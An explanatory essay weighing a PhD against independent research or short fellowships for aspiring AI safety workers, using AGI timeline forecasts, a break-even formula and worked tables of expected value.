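# PhD, independent research or a shorter commitment: career decisions in AI safety under short AI timelines

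## What is the choice, and who faces it?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people who want to work in it must first decide how long to train. In December 2026, for example, a computer science graduate might have a PhD offer for the following September. The same person could instead apply for a grant to do independent research for a year, or for a fellowship that pairs newcomers with a mentor for a few months. At the usual American pace, the PhD would end in spring 2033. Some developers of the most capable AI systems expect machines to do the work of AI researchers well before then, possibly during the student's second year.

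Students have always weighed long training against an early start. In AI safety, they also face the possibility that the training will outlast the period in which a human researcher can make much difference. A doctorate could then use up the years that mattered most, but a student who turns down a PhD for this reason may spend a long career without the degree if that period lasts longer than expected.

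### The three paths

A PhD is a research degree that usually takes three to seven years. The student works under a supervisor, publishes papers and writes a thesis for examiners to judge.

Independent researchers work without a university or employer. They live on savings or a short grant, choose their own research question, and have no supervisor unless they find one. Grants commonly last from a few months to a year, so anyone who stays independent has to keep raising money.

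The third option is a lower-commitment path, such as a course, fellowship, research assistantship or job, that lasts from weeks to about two years and is easy to leave. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described a fast version to Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026: eleven essential readings, an introductory course from the training organisation BlueDot, conversations with people at the places where one wants to work, a portfolio project and a broad round of applications. Todd thought a couple of months could be enough to get in, even without a background in AI, though he was speaking mainly of operations, communications and policy. His estimate is less likely to hold for research posts, where the question of a PhD comes up most.

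In practice, people mix these paths. A fellow can go on to a doctorate, a doctoral student can publish safety research long before graduating, and an applicant can try for all three paths in the same month.

### How long a doctorate takes

The 1,772 people who earned a research doctorate in computer science in the United States in the 2024 academic year (July 2023 to June 2024) took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme. Counted from the start of graduate school, which for some includes a separate master's degree, the median was 6.8 years. The median graduate was 30 years old. These figures come from *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table published by NCSES, the federal science statistics agency. Most of these graduates therefore began their doctorates around 2018, and the figures exclude students who left early.

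European doctorates are formally shorter, but they often overrun. *Doctoral School Computer Science*, from Graz University of Technology in Austria, lists a formal duration of three years and an average of four to five. Most Dutch contracts last four years, but candidates take five on average, according to *Four-year contract, five+ years of work* (2025) by PNN, the national network of PhD candidates. The Dutch average for computing is higher, at 65.9 months, or about five and a half years, according to *PhD graduates; experiences and duration PhD track*, a 2019 survey by the Dutch statistics office, CBS, that reached back to doctorates from the early 1990s.

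The European University Association (EUA, 2025) asked 217 universities in 37 countries how long their full-time doctoral graduates take on average, across all fields. Forty per cent answered three to four years, 28% said four and a half, and 26% said five or more. In the EUA's previous survey, from 2017 and 2018, 51% answered three to four years, though the two samples contain different universities. A European PhD may therefore take about a year less than an American one. Part of this difference comes from how the time is counted, because European programmes normally expect a master's degree at entry, while American figures include the master's if the student took it at the same university in the same field.

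The application calendar adds to these totals. Most American programmes close applications in December and start about nine months later, in August or September. Someone who decides in January 2027 to apply has just missed the deadline and would start in September 2028, twenty months later. European universities often advertise posts one at a time throughout the year, so the wait there can be shorter. The graduate who already has an offer still has nine months before September, enough time for a fellowship.

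### What the forecasts are forecasts of

The discussion centers on two milestones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Automated AI R&D is the point at which AI systems do AI research and development with little human work. Automated AI R&D could arrive first because it requires competence in only one line of work. It is also more directly relevant to future safety researchers, because that work is close to their own.

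One milestone could also lead to the other. Todd told Qureshi that once AI can do AI research, a single company could deploy the equivalent of about ten million researchers and perhaps fit five years of progress into one. People disagree about whether that would happen, and this explains much of their disagreement over dates.

In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the possible dates of the event. Forecasters often report only the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two people can share a median of 2034 while one gives a 15% chance of the event happening by the end of 2031 and the other gives 40%. Only the second has what people in the field call short timelines, with a large share of the probability falling within about five years, roughly the length of a PhD. For someone about to start a doctorate, that early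 share matters more than the median.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years (Tasneem Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, October 2026). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His estimate has shortened quickly. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). The June window ran from 2029 to 2031, and the October one runs from late 2028 to late 2029. Hassabis attached no probability to the newer window, so it is hard to say how likely he thinks later dates are.

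In *Import AI 455*, his newsletter of 4 May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. He did not expect this in 2026, and thought a first demonstration would probably use a model behind the frontier, which costs less to train. Clark conceded that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that it may not need to, since most progress in the field comes from scaling up a working system, finding what breaks and fixing it.

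The forecast of Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, differs widely from both. In a conversation with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours on 2 July 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that makes science and technology advance at twice their earlier pace. He chose this definition to mark the deadline by which safety work must have produced results. His uncertainty is wide. He could not rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months, and he thought it possible, though unlikely, that it would come before the current American presidential term ends in January 2029.

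Clark and Ord differ partly because of how they define their terms. A laboratory could automate its own research some years before the pace of science worldwide doubles, and Ord expects delays of that kind. He argued that even a superintelligent system might leave the data centre like a brilliant graduate with no job experience, and need six months to twenty years to reach senior level, depending on the job. The rest of the difference is real disagreement, as Ord thinks AI that improves itself will probably not cause an explosive rise in capability, though he finds the possibility credible enough to prepare for.

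The forecasts fall at very different points in the graduate's calendar. Clark's date comes in the second year of the doctorate. Hassabis's window runs from that year to early in the third. Ord's median falls about five years after graduation. Working out how many useful years the graduate would lose to the degree in each case takes a separate calculation.

### How the question changed

In 2022 a master's student of artificial intelligence in Amsterdam asked publicly whether to pursue a PhD or go into engineering. The student gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within fifteen years, and had planned on a PhD of four to five years followed by a research post at a safety organisation. Engineering now looked attractive because it needed less preparation. One commenter pointed out that a researcher's contribution grows gradually rather than starting at graduation. Another advised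 applying to organisations and doctoral programmes at the same time, and taking a job if offered one. A third was wary of basing the decision on a forecast, and preferred whichever choice would hold up best if the forecast turned out wrong.

That student's median was around 2037, roughly a decade after the planned PhD would have ended, and the student still thought that was soon enough to reconsider doing one. Ord's median, as of 2026, is within a year of the student's, but more prominent people now name dates that would fall during a PhD than did in 2022.

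From 2023 to 2025, Alex Lawsen, Adam Gleave, Bilal Chughtai and others wrote longer posts for and against the doctorate. 80,000 Hours had earlier told aspiring technical researchers that the usual first step was a PhD in machine learning at a good university. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on the transition to AGI, because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was limited time to influence the transition before laws and norms became fixed. It encouraged readers to check whether they were acting in line with their own best-guess timelines, and to consider work that would have an effect sooner.

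The organisation called the move a bet that might not succeed, and some readers agreed that it was risky. One objection was that a broad career service refined over thirteen years would be hard to replace, and that people would find it harder to enter fields such as nuclear risk and biosecurity, which matter even if AGI is near. By May 2026 Todd was presenting three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and saying that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline.

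In January 2026 the European University Association (EUA) published a second set of findings from its survey, on policy for doctoral education in light of geopolitical change and the rise of AI (*EUA publishes survey report on policies in doctoral education*, 2026). In April it called for universities to join a working group on "navigating artificial intelligence in doctoral education". In both cases EUA assumed that people will keep taking doctorates and focused on how to run them. The Amsterdam student's question, whether to begin one at all, has been discussed mostly within the AI safety community.

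### Who gives the advice

Hassabis and Clark work for companies building the systems in question. They can see results before the public does, but their employers benefit when investors and recruits believe that AGI is close. Clark's inside knowledge may matter less than it seems to, since he wrote that his view stems primarily from public information. Readers can check that evidence themselves, which they cannot do when a newspaper interview gives only an estimate.

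Career advisers speak with many people who are making this decision, and they hear from employers about which candidates are hard to find. 80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and its 2025 plan included more headhunting for AI roles. Its work succeeds when people move into jobs, which probably affects how it views a five-year degree.

Professors have seen some students become researchers and others fail to, so they can judge better than most people what supervision adds. But they also need students, since universities that responded to EUA's survey estimated on average that doctoral candidates make up about a third of their researchers. A professor who urges a strong applicant to accept a place is therefore also recruiting, not only giving advice.

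Former PhD students have firsthand experience of a doctorate, but usually in only one research group. In the Dutch survey by CBS, 92% of computing PhD graduates were satisfied with their doctorate in hindsight. The survey did not include people who had quit or people who had never enrolled and had spent those years working.

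## How much does a delay of several years cost?

The cost depends on how likely AGI is to arrive before a late starter gets going. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Alex Lawsen, 2023) shows how to estimate that cost from a forecast. Lawsen advised people on careers at 80,000 Hours but was giving his own view. He used a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The users gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years later, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived.

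Lawsen left out the 9% because no career plan could make a difference there. Of the remaining 91 percentage points, 41 belong to futures in which someone who waited six years would still be in time. A six-year delay therefore keeps 41/91, or 45%, of the career's value, and is worthwhile if it makes the person at least about 2.2 times as effective. These forecasts are almost four years old, and only the method is still useful.

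Lawsen thought his calculation overstated the loss from a delay. It treats all work after AGI as worthless, which he considered very unlikely, and leaves out anything the student achieves before graduating.

### The break-even multiplier

A fuller calculation also counts the work the student does during the PhD. Let S(t) be the chance that AGI has not arrived t years from now, and let d be the length of the PhD in years. Then A, the integral ∫ S(t) dt from 0 to d, is the expected number of years of the PhD completed before AGI. B, the same integral from d to the end of the career, is the expected number of working years after the PhD and before AGI.

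Count a year of work on the direct path as 1. A PhD student produces some share of that each year, r, and after graduating produces M a year. Work after AGI counts for nothing. The direct path then yields A + B in total and the PhD yields rA + MB. The two are equal when

M = (A + B − rA) / B = 1 + (1 − r) × A/B

M is the break-even multiplier, or how many times more productive the training must make a person to offset the delay. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, at a rate λ, then S(t) = e^(−λt) and the formula becomes M = r + (1 − r)e^(λd).

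As an illustration, take a five-year PhD and three different beliefs about when AGI will come.

| Belief about AGI | Expected years before AGI, during the PhD (A) | Expected years before AGI, after the PhD (B) | Break-even if r = 0 | Break-even if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year, median 5 years | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Equally likely at any time in the next 10 years | 3.75 | 1.25 | 4 | 2.5 |
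| As above, but with a 10% chance of no AGI during a 40-year career | 3.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The first two beliefs have the same median, and under both the student can expect almost the same number of useful years during the PhD, but the expected number of years after it differs. With a constant yearly chance of AGI (about 13% here), AGI may still be decades away when the student graduates. If AGI must come within ten years, a student who graduates before it arrives has at most five years left, and two and a half on average. The ten-year limit therefore doubles the break-even multiplier, or raises it by about two-thirds if the student works at half strength during the degree.

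Lawsen's shortcut leaves this out because it compares only the chance that AGI is still ahead at the start of the delay with the chance at the end. It matches the full sum when the yearly chance is constant, but for the second belief it would give 2 instead of 4.

The third belief moves a tenth of the probability into a long tail, and the break-even multiplier falls from 4 to 1.8. A tail of that size is plausible, since the forecasters Lawsen used gave an 11% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2050, and the slowest of the three scenarios Todd gave 80,000 Hours is a long plateau. But about three-quarters of the student's expected working years after the PhD now come from a future the student thinks has a 10% chance, because the formula gives a year of work in 2055 the same weight as a year in 2029. Todd objected to this weighting in a reply to Lawsen because he thinks early work is worth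 more.

The break-even value also rises with the length of the degree. With the constant yearly chance and r = 0.5, it is about 1.3 for a three-year doctorate, 1.6 for one of 5.7 years (the US median in computer science) and 1.8 for one of seven years.

### What the forecasts of 2026 imply

In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with quartiles at March 2028 and October 2036. The graduate with an offer for September 2027 would finish in spring 2033, between the median and the upper quartile, so these forecasts imply a 25% to 50% chance of finishing before AGI. By Lawsen's shortcut, the degree would have to make the graduate roughly two to four times as effective to justify the delay, not counting any work done as a student.

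Ord's (2026) forecast gives a much lower figure. *Broad Timelines* puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about one in five. Ord was considering whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have a real effect, and concluded that the project kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning gives a five-year PhD a break-even multiplier of 1.25. Ord listed finishing a PhD among projects that are slow to produce results. He guessed that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to do so, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

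At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. For someone whose median is one year away, and who assumes the same chance of arrival each year, a five-year PhD with no useful output breaks even only if it makes them 32 times as productive, which no degree is likely to do.

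Lawsen advised against taking any such curve at face value. Forecasts of this kind are unreliable, he argued, so a reader should flatten the distribution by putting more probability on both early and late dates. Recent forecasting errors are a reason not to add probability only to the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, and forecasters might expect too much progress over the next eighteen.

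### What a student gets done

If r is 1, the student does as much useful work during the PhD as on the direct path, so the break-even multiplier is 1 under every forecast and timelines don't affect the decision. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much safety research a doctoral student produces.

Lawsen thought it "badly wrong" to treat a PhD as a pure delay. He compared it to an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American programme can look more like school because of the classes. As examples of research done during a PhD, he gave the thesis of Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and a paper that Collin Burns published in his second year. A commenter on another post made the same point about Stephen Casper, and added that someone who takes a PhD in an unrelated field just to build skills gives up more.

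These people's work became well known, so their cases are weak evidence about the average student. Someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany gives a bleaker account in *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*. The former student thinks most papers have no effect outside academia, partly because academics often cannot tell which problems matter to the companies building advanced AI. The former student also regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of computing power, but called this a medium-sized problem, since academics can test many ideas on smaller models and hope that someone with a larger budget takes them up.

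Neither side has measured r. Because r is a ratio, weak output during a PhD has to be compared with what the same person would have done otherwise. Papers written outside universities can also go unnoticed, and a year of failed job applications produces no research. For someone with no better offer, r could be close to 1 or above it. It is probably much lower for someone who could join a strong safety team now.

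Lawsen also argues that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from something like today's most advanced models, which are harder to work on at universities than at companies. The student may therefore be least useful if AGI arrives before graduation, when the work done during the degree is all that the student ever contributes.

### Learning on the direct path

The formula also assumes that a newcomer on the direct path is fully productive from the first day. In practice, newcomers spend most of their first couple of years learning the basics. Lawsen argued that a PhD therefore removes the most junior years of a career rather than delaying every year of it.

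Suppose a newcomer achieves half as much a year in the first five years as later. With the constant yearly chance and a median of five years, the break-even multiplier falls from 2 to 1.5 for a student who produces nothing, and from 1.5 to 1.25 for one who works at half the newcomer's rate. The delay therefore loses less work, but the new PhD must now outperform someone with five years of experience in the job, which is harder than outperforming a beginner.

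How long people take to become useful depends on the role they want. Research leads set a research direction and guide others. In Gleave, Ortega and McGowan's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, a researcher who enjoyed his own PhD, estimated that acquiring the skill and experience for this role typically takes around five years. If he is right, skipping the PhD does not save an aspiring research lead five years, because most of that time goes on learning to lead research, which any path would require.

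Contributing to somebody else's project can take much less time. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* thought people tend to overestimate the experience they need. The commenter said that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally already had a background in AI or machine learning, and that several respected senior researchers had only a few years of research experience. The early years on the direct path are valuable for people like these, so they lose more from a delay.

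### Work after AGI

Work may also keep some of its value after AGI, as Lawsen pointed out in his reply to Todd, especially under Metaculus's definitions. The median forecast on Metaculus is a gap of 28 months between the first "weakly general" AI and the first superintelligent one, with quartiles of about eight months and almost ten years. A safety researcher might still have plenty to do in that gap.

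If work stays fully useful for two years after AGI, the break-even multiplier for a student with no output drops from 4 to 2.9 when AGI is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, but only from 2 to 1.9 with the constant yearly chance. The two extra years help most when little time would otherwise remain after graduation.

The formula could also underestimate the loss from a delay. If automated AI R&D comes some years before AGI, human safety researchers may lose much of their usefulness early. In the same discussion, Todd advised counting the time until the serious risk arrives and not worrying about which definition of AGI has been met. A future researcher may do better to use the date of automated AI R&D in the formula instead of the date of AGI.

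### "Within ten years" and "in ten years"

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan's rule of thumb is that five years of training looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is ten years away, because about five years would remain for research.

Tamsin Leake replied that this treats "probably within ten years" as if it meant "in approximately ten years", a mistake Leake thought people often make. A person who expects transformative AI in about ten years can study for five and then do research for five. A person who expects it within ten years has to allow for it arriving next year and so, depending on how likely each year is, should start research as soon as possible.

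The formula supports Leake's advice to start at once for someone who is sure that AI will come within ten years, but much less for someone who puts the chance at a half. If AI arrives exactly ten years from now, a five-year PhD with no useful output has a break-even multiplier of 2. If AI is certain to arrive within ten years and any date is equally likely, the multiplier is 4. But Leake also described "within ten years" as a half-life, with an even chance of arrival by the tenth year. With a constant yearly chance, that belief gives a multiplier of only 1.4, because AI is as likely to come after year ten as before it, and the long careers possible if it comes late more than make up for the losses if it comes early.

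Another commenter answered that research does not have to be useful in every future. If a PhD makes a person's research three times as good, it may be better to do that research for half as long. The commenter thought a factor of three plausible because research is heavy-tailed (a small share of it accounts for much of the value), but heavy tails alone do not show that a PhD brings a gain of that size. The commenter was objecting only to Leake's argument, and also advised people motivated by existential risk against PhDs that do not contribute directly to alignment.

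A five-year PhD leaves "half the time" if AI arrives exactly in year ten. Working at three times the quality for the remaining five years then produces one and a half times the output of ten ordinary years. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the ten years, the PhD leaves only a quarter of the expected working time, and tripling the quality doesn't make up for the loss on its own. It does if the student also gets at least a third as much useful work done during the degree as they would in the same years on the direct path.

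### Personal fit against timelines

Lawsen told readers not to rely much on his arithmetic. He mainly argued that people gain more from asking how well they suit a particular PhD than from refining their timelines. PhDs differ in how much direction and support the supervisor gives, how large the research group is, how closely its members work together, and how many classes the programme requires. The job a student wants afterwards may also not require the degree. Lawsen thought that many people should not do a PhD under any timeline, and that starting one before checking whether they could go straight into the work seemed like a mistake.

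In the formula, fit affects both the work done during the PhD and the productivity gain afterwards. Suppose two students both have a median of five years and a constant yearly chance. The first has an attentive supervisor and a safety topic, works at 70% of the direct-path rate during the PhD, and is twice as productive afterwards. The second is unhappy and studies something unrelated, works at 20% of the direct-path rate during the PhD, and is 10% more productive afterwards. Compared with the direct path, the first student does 35% more useful work in total and the second does 35% less. Fit can therefore easily decide whether a PhD is worthwhile, but if the median falls to two and a half years, even the first student barely breaks even.

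Tristan Cook made a similar objection to Lawsen's post. Cook agreed that fit matters and that nobody should plan around a median, but argued that because timelines had shortened, the best number of people doing PhDs had probably fallen and the "personal fit bar" for starting one should rise. Cook also worried that the post would nudge more people into PhDs. Lawsen replied that fit changes the value of the options a great deal and timelines only a little, and that he distrusted any attempt to decide centrally how many people should take each path. The second point doesn't address Cook's objection, because each applicant can apply a higher bar without anyone setting a quota.

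Their disagreement over the first point depends on the tail of the distribution of AGI arrival dates. The table gives the break-even multiplier for a five-year PhD with r = 0.5, first with a constant yearly chance of AGI, and then with a 10% chance that AGI does not arrive during a 40-year career.

| Median for AGI, leaving aside the plateau | Break-even, constant yearly chance | Break-even, with a 10% chance of a plateau |
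|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 years | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 16.5 | 1.2 |

The fit needed to justify a PhD hardly changes as the median shortens if the plateau is included, but rises steeply below a median of five years if it is not. Lawsen is therefore right that fit matters more in the first case, and Cook's argument holds in the second. In the bottom row, though, almost all of the expected work after the PhD happens during the plateau. Someone with very short timelines can therefore disregard them only if safety research seems as valuable when AGI is still decades away as it is in the next few years. For anyone who doubts that, a PhD makes sense only if it is a much better fit.

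## Which timeline should a person plan for?

The break-even multiplier gives a year of work before AGI the same value whether AGI comes soon or late, but a person's work may make much more difference under one timeline than under another. People in AI safety use "leverage" to mean how much difference the work makes if a given timeline is correct. A timeline matters to a plan in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage, so the most likely timeline isn't necessarily the one to plan for.

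A modest difference in how much a person could achieve under each timeline can change which one they should plan for. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord took a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and divided it by American presidential terms. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo gave it a 28% chance of arriving before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but someone who could achieve more than 1.25 times as much if such AI arrives in the current term rather than the next should give the current term more weight. Ord thought it would clearly be a mistake to plan only for the most likely term, since Kokotajlo gave a 65% chance that the AI would arrive in some other term.

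### Is early work worth more?

In a March 2023 reply to Lawsen, Todd argued that people who help build the AI safety field achieve more by starting early, because the first recruits have time to bring in others. He thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year and that, if timelines were short, it would still be growing by 10% to 20% a year when the danger arrived. He put a year of field-building in 2023 at three to ten times the value of a year in 2033. Steady growth of 10% to 20% gives only 2.6 to 6.2 times over a decade, so the top of his range requires faster growth for some years.

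Some research also has to happen in sequence, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Todd argued that a hundred people working for one year will therefore achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. If AGI is near, hiring more people cannot make up for a late start.

Todd concluded that people should act as if timelines were shorter than they think. Suppose they give equal probability to AGI within ten years, a medium timeline and a long one. He suggested that the best division of effort might be 70% for AGI within ten years and 15% for each of the others. Some people would still spend years building skills, but fewer people than usual. A community dividing its effort in proportion to probability times leverage would arrive at this split if work aimed at the next ten years had about 4.7 times the leverage of work aimed at either later period. Todd gave the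 percentages only as an illustration and said the size of these effects was hard to estimate.

Lawsen agreed that he would want to include the field's growth in a fuller model, but listed effects that work in the opposite direction. People who do their research just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like. Research leads may also become more useful as the field grows, if most newcomers continue to be junior and need direction. This matters for anyone considering a PhD, because growth makes one more junior researcher less valuable but could make someone who can supervise ten of them more valuable. Todd conceded that work might gain value closer to AGI.

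Lawsen also gave an argument for Todd's side. People who plan for a short timeline can still change course if they learn that AGI is further away, while those who plan for a long one may not find out they were wrong until AGI arrives.

Nine years earlier, when AGI seemed much further off, Ord discussed many of these effects in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He called the main reason to wait "nearsightedness", meaning that people who work on a distant danger may pick the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But work that recruits people or corrects the direction of the whole effort could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also counted education among the things to do early, since a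 degree taken at the start of a career leaves more years to use it.

Ord was least sure about the need to do tasks in sequence. The examples he knew from business suggested that a long chain of tasks needs a head start of at most a couple of years. If safety research is similar, Todd's second argument is a reason for some work to start soon, but it adds little to the case against any particular person doing a five-year degree.

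In 2014 Ord recommended that the field spend about a decade mostly on training, recruiting and setting direction, then do more research on specific risks. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. The decade of preparation is now over, and many forecasts now predict human-level AI sooner, so under his schedule the field should now focus more on direct research. But that schedule was for the field as a whole, and a graduate who is 22 in 2026 has not had ten years to prepare.

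Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put numbers on the trade-off. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years ("soon", S) with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that ("later", L). He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. If AI comes soon, x is small and each year counts for more. The value of work aimed at S, relative to work aimed at L, is

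p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant work done today would be to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate how early and late AI compare on each. Their median estimates were that early AI is 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that late AI will receive 10 times as much work in total. The last two figures give work on early AI 15 times the leverage, so extra work on it came out as 3.3 times as valuable despite the lower probability.

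Cotton-Barratt then repeated the calculation for work whose main effect is to attract more work. If the field grows exponentially, someone who enlarges it by 1% today leaves it 1% larger at every later date, so the date when people need the solution no longer affects the calculation. The value of work aimed at early AI relative to work aimed at late AI is then the ratio of probabilities, 0.22, multiplied by the ratio of past work on the two problems, for which the median was 3. This gives 0.66, which makes work aimed at late AI worth about 50% more. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two results.

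The estimates came from only five to eight people, and the direct value of early work ranged from 0.12 times that of late work with everyone's lowest answers to 153 times with everyone's highest. The odds have also changed since then, as Metaculus users now put well over half of the probability before 2035, when Cotton-Barratt's early period ends. With those odds and his other medians, both calculations favour early AI. But a person can't decide whether to do a PhD from them, because AGI in 2028 and AGI in 2034 both count as "soon". A student who starts in 2027 would still be in the first years of the degree in 2028 but would have graduated by 2034.

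### What success would be worth

Leverage also depends on how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) applies this to preventing AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The value of preventive work is how much it reduces the risk of takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without one. Many arguments for prioritizing short timelines are based only on the reduction in risk.

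Forethought compared three dates for fully automated AI R&D. If it comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build the first transformative AI, in a world much like the present one, with no binding international agreements and little time between automation and superintelligence. If it comes by the end of 2035, the United States will probably still lead, though perhaps through different companies or a government project, and institutions will have had a decade to get used to AI. If it comes by 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation will probably be slower, giving people more time to react.

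Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, then estimated the chance of a near-best future at each date, assuming no AI takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, having enough people with good values in power, and those people avoiding serious mistakes when they decide what to aim for. Mia's figures for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. Her results for 2035 and 2045 were 0.27 and 0.14. Will was far more pessimistic, with 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but both rated 2035 highest and 2045 lowest. The future is worth 1.29 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one by Mia's figures, and 1.54 times by Will's. The 2027 timeline loses value mainly because fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 timeline loses value mainly because authoritarian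 governments are likely to have more influence.

Someone therefore has more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by about 30% to 50% more than they could on the 2035 timeline. A person who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. Forethought found it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once meet this condition, because skilled people will be scarce and there will be no time to train more. It concluded that funders have more leverage on the longer timeline. Nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, but with more time new organisations can grow, and a donor may be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers.

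Growth thus affects the comparison in two opposite ways. Forethought estimated that the effective altruism community, from which many AI safety workers and donors come, had grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. The community could then do more on the later timeline, but each member would be a smaller part of it, which is why Todd could use growth as an argument for acting early.

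Forethought's advice to concentrate on short timelines applies much more to someone who could join a safety team next month than to the graduate with a PhD offer, who is not a funder and in most cases cannot start at once. A newcomer who needs a year to become useful has little leverage if AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, however scarce good researchers are. The doctorate would end in spring 2033, leaving between two and three years of work before the end of 2035, when Forethought thinks success is worth the most.

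Which timeline to plan for also depends on the subject of the work. Some people hope to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, for instance by making AI-assisted coups harder or helping societies reason well. Their work is valuable only if no takeover happens, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines. It tentatively recommends that they plan for dates such as 2045, which makes a long training less of a drawback for them.

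Forethought published the note as rough work. The researchers called several of the probabilities "illegible guesses" and wrote that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They were more confident that the calculation should include the value of a future without takeover.

### Kidd's procedure

Ryan Kidd, who has helped to lead the AI safety research fellowship MATS, offered individuals a way to do this for themselves in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). He had noticed people adopting short timelines and dropping everything for research that might pay off quickly, though many lacked the experience to contribute much to it. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value. Kidd asked people to do the following:

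1. Write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe if its date were right.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

Kidd's dates were about four, nine and nineteen years away when he wrote. The same intervals now give roughly 2030, 2035 and 2045.

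An example with invented numbers shows where the procedure can go wrong. Suppose a person gives the three dates probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and has three options. The first is a plan for short timelines, such as taking the first available safety job. The second is a PhD, and the third is a flexible plan, such as a research job that leaves time for study. The table gives each plan's value at each date in arbitrary units.

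| Plan | AGI in 4 years (0.4) | AGI in 9 years (0.35) | AGI in 19 years (0.25) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline plan | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5.55 |
| PhD | 1 | 10 | 8 | 5.9 |
| Flexible plan | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |

The short-timeline plan is the best choice for someone who is certain of the earliest date, and the PhD is best for either of the later ones. Under Kidd's procedure, the short-timeline plan scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, while the PhD scores 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 and 0.25 × 8 = 2 for the two later dates, so the person takes the safety job. The procedure selects the plan with the lowest expected value of the three because it ignores what each plan is worth if its date turns out to be wrong, and because it counts the PhD's value at the two later dates separately instead of adding them. The flexible plan is never compared because it isn't the best plan for any single date.

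Kidd partly anticipated this problem. The "~" in his title means "approximately", and he suggested blending the different plans, especially for people who are averse to risk and want to achieve something whichever date is right. In the example, though, the flexible plan has the highest expected value, so even someone who doesn't mind risk should prefer it. Kidd's shortcut is safe only when each plan is nearly worthless outside its own date. In other cases the whole table is needed, and filling it in takes only a few more multiplications.

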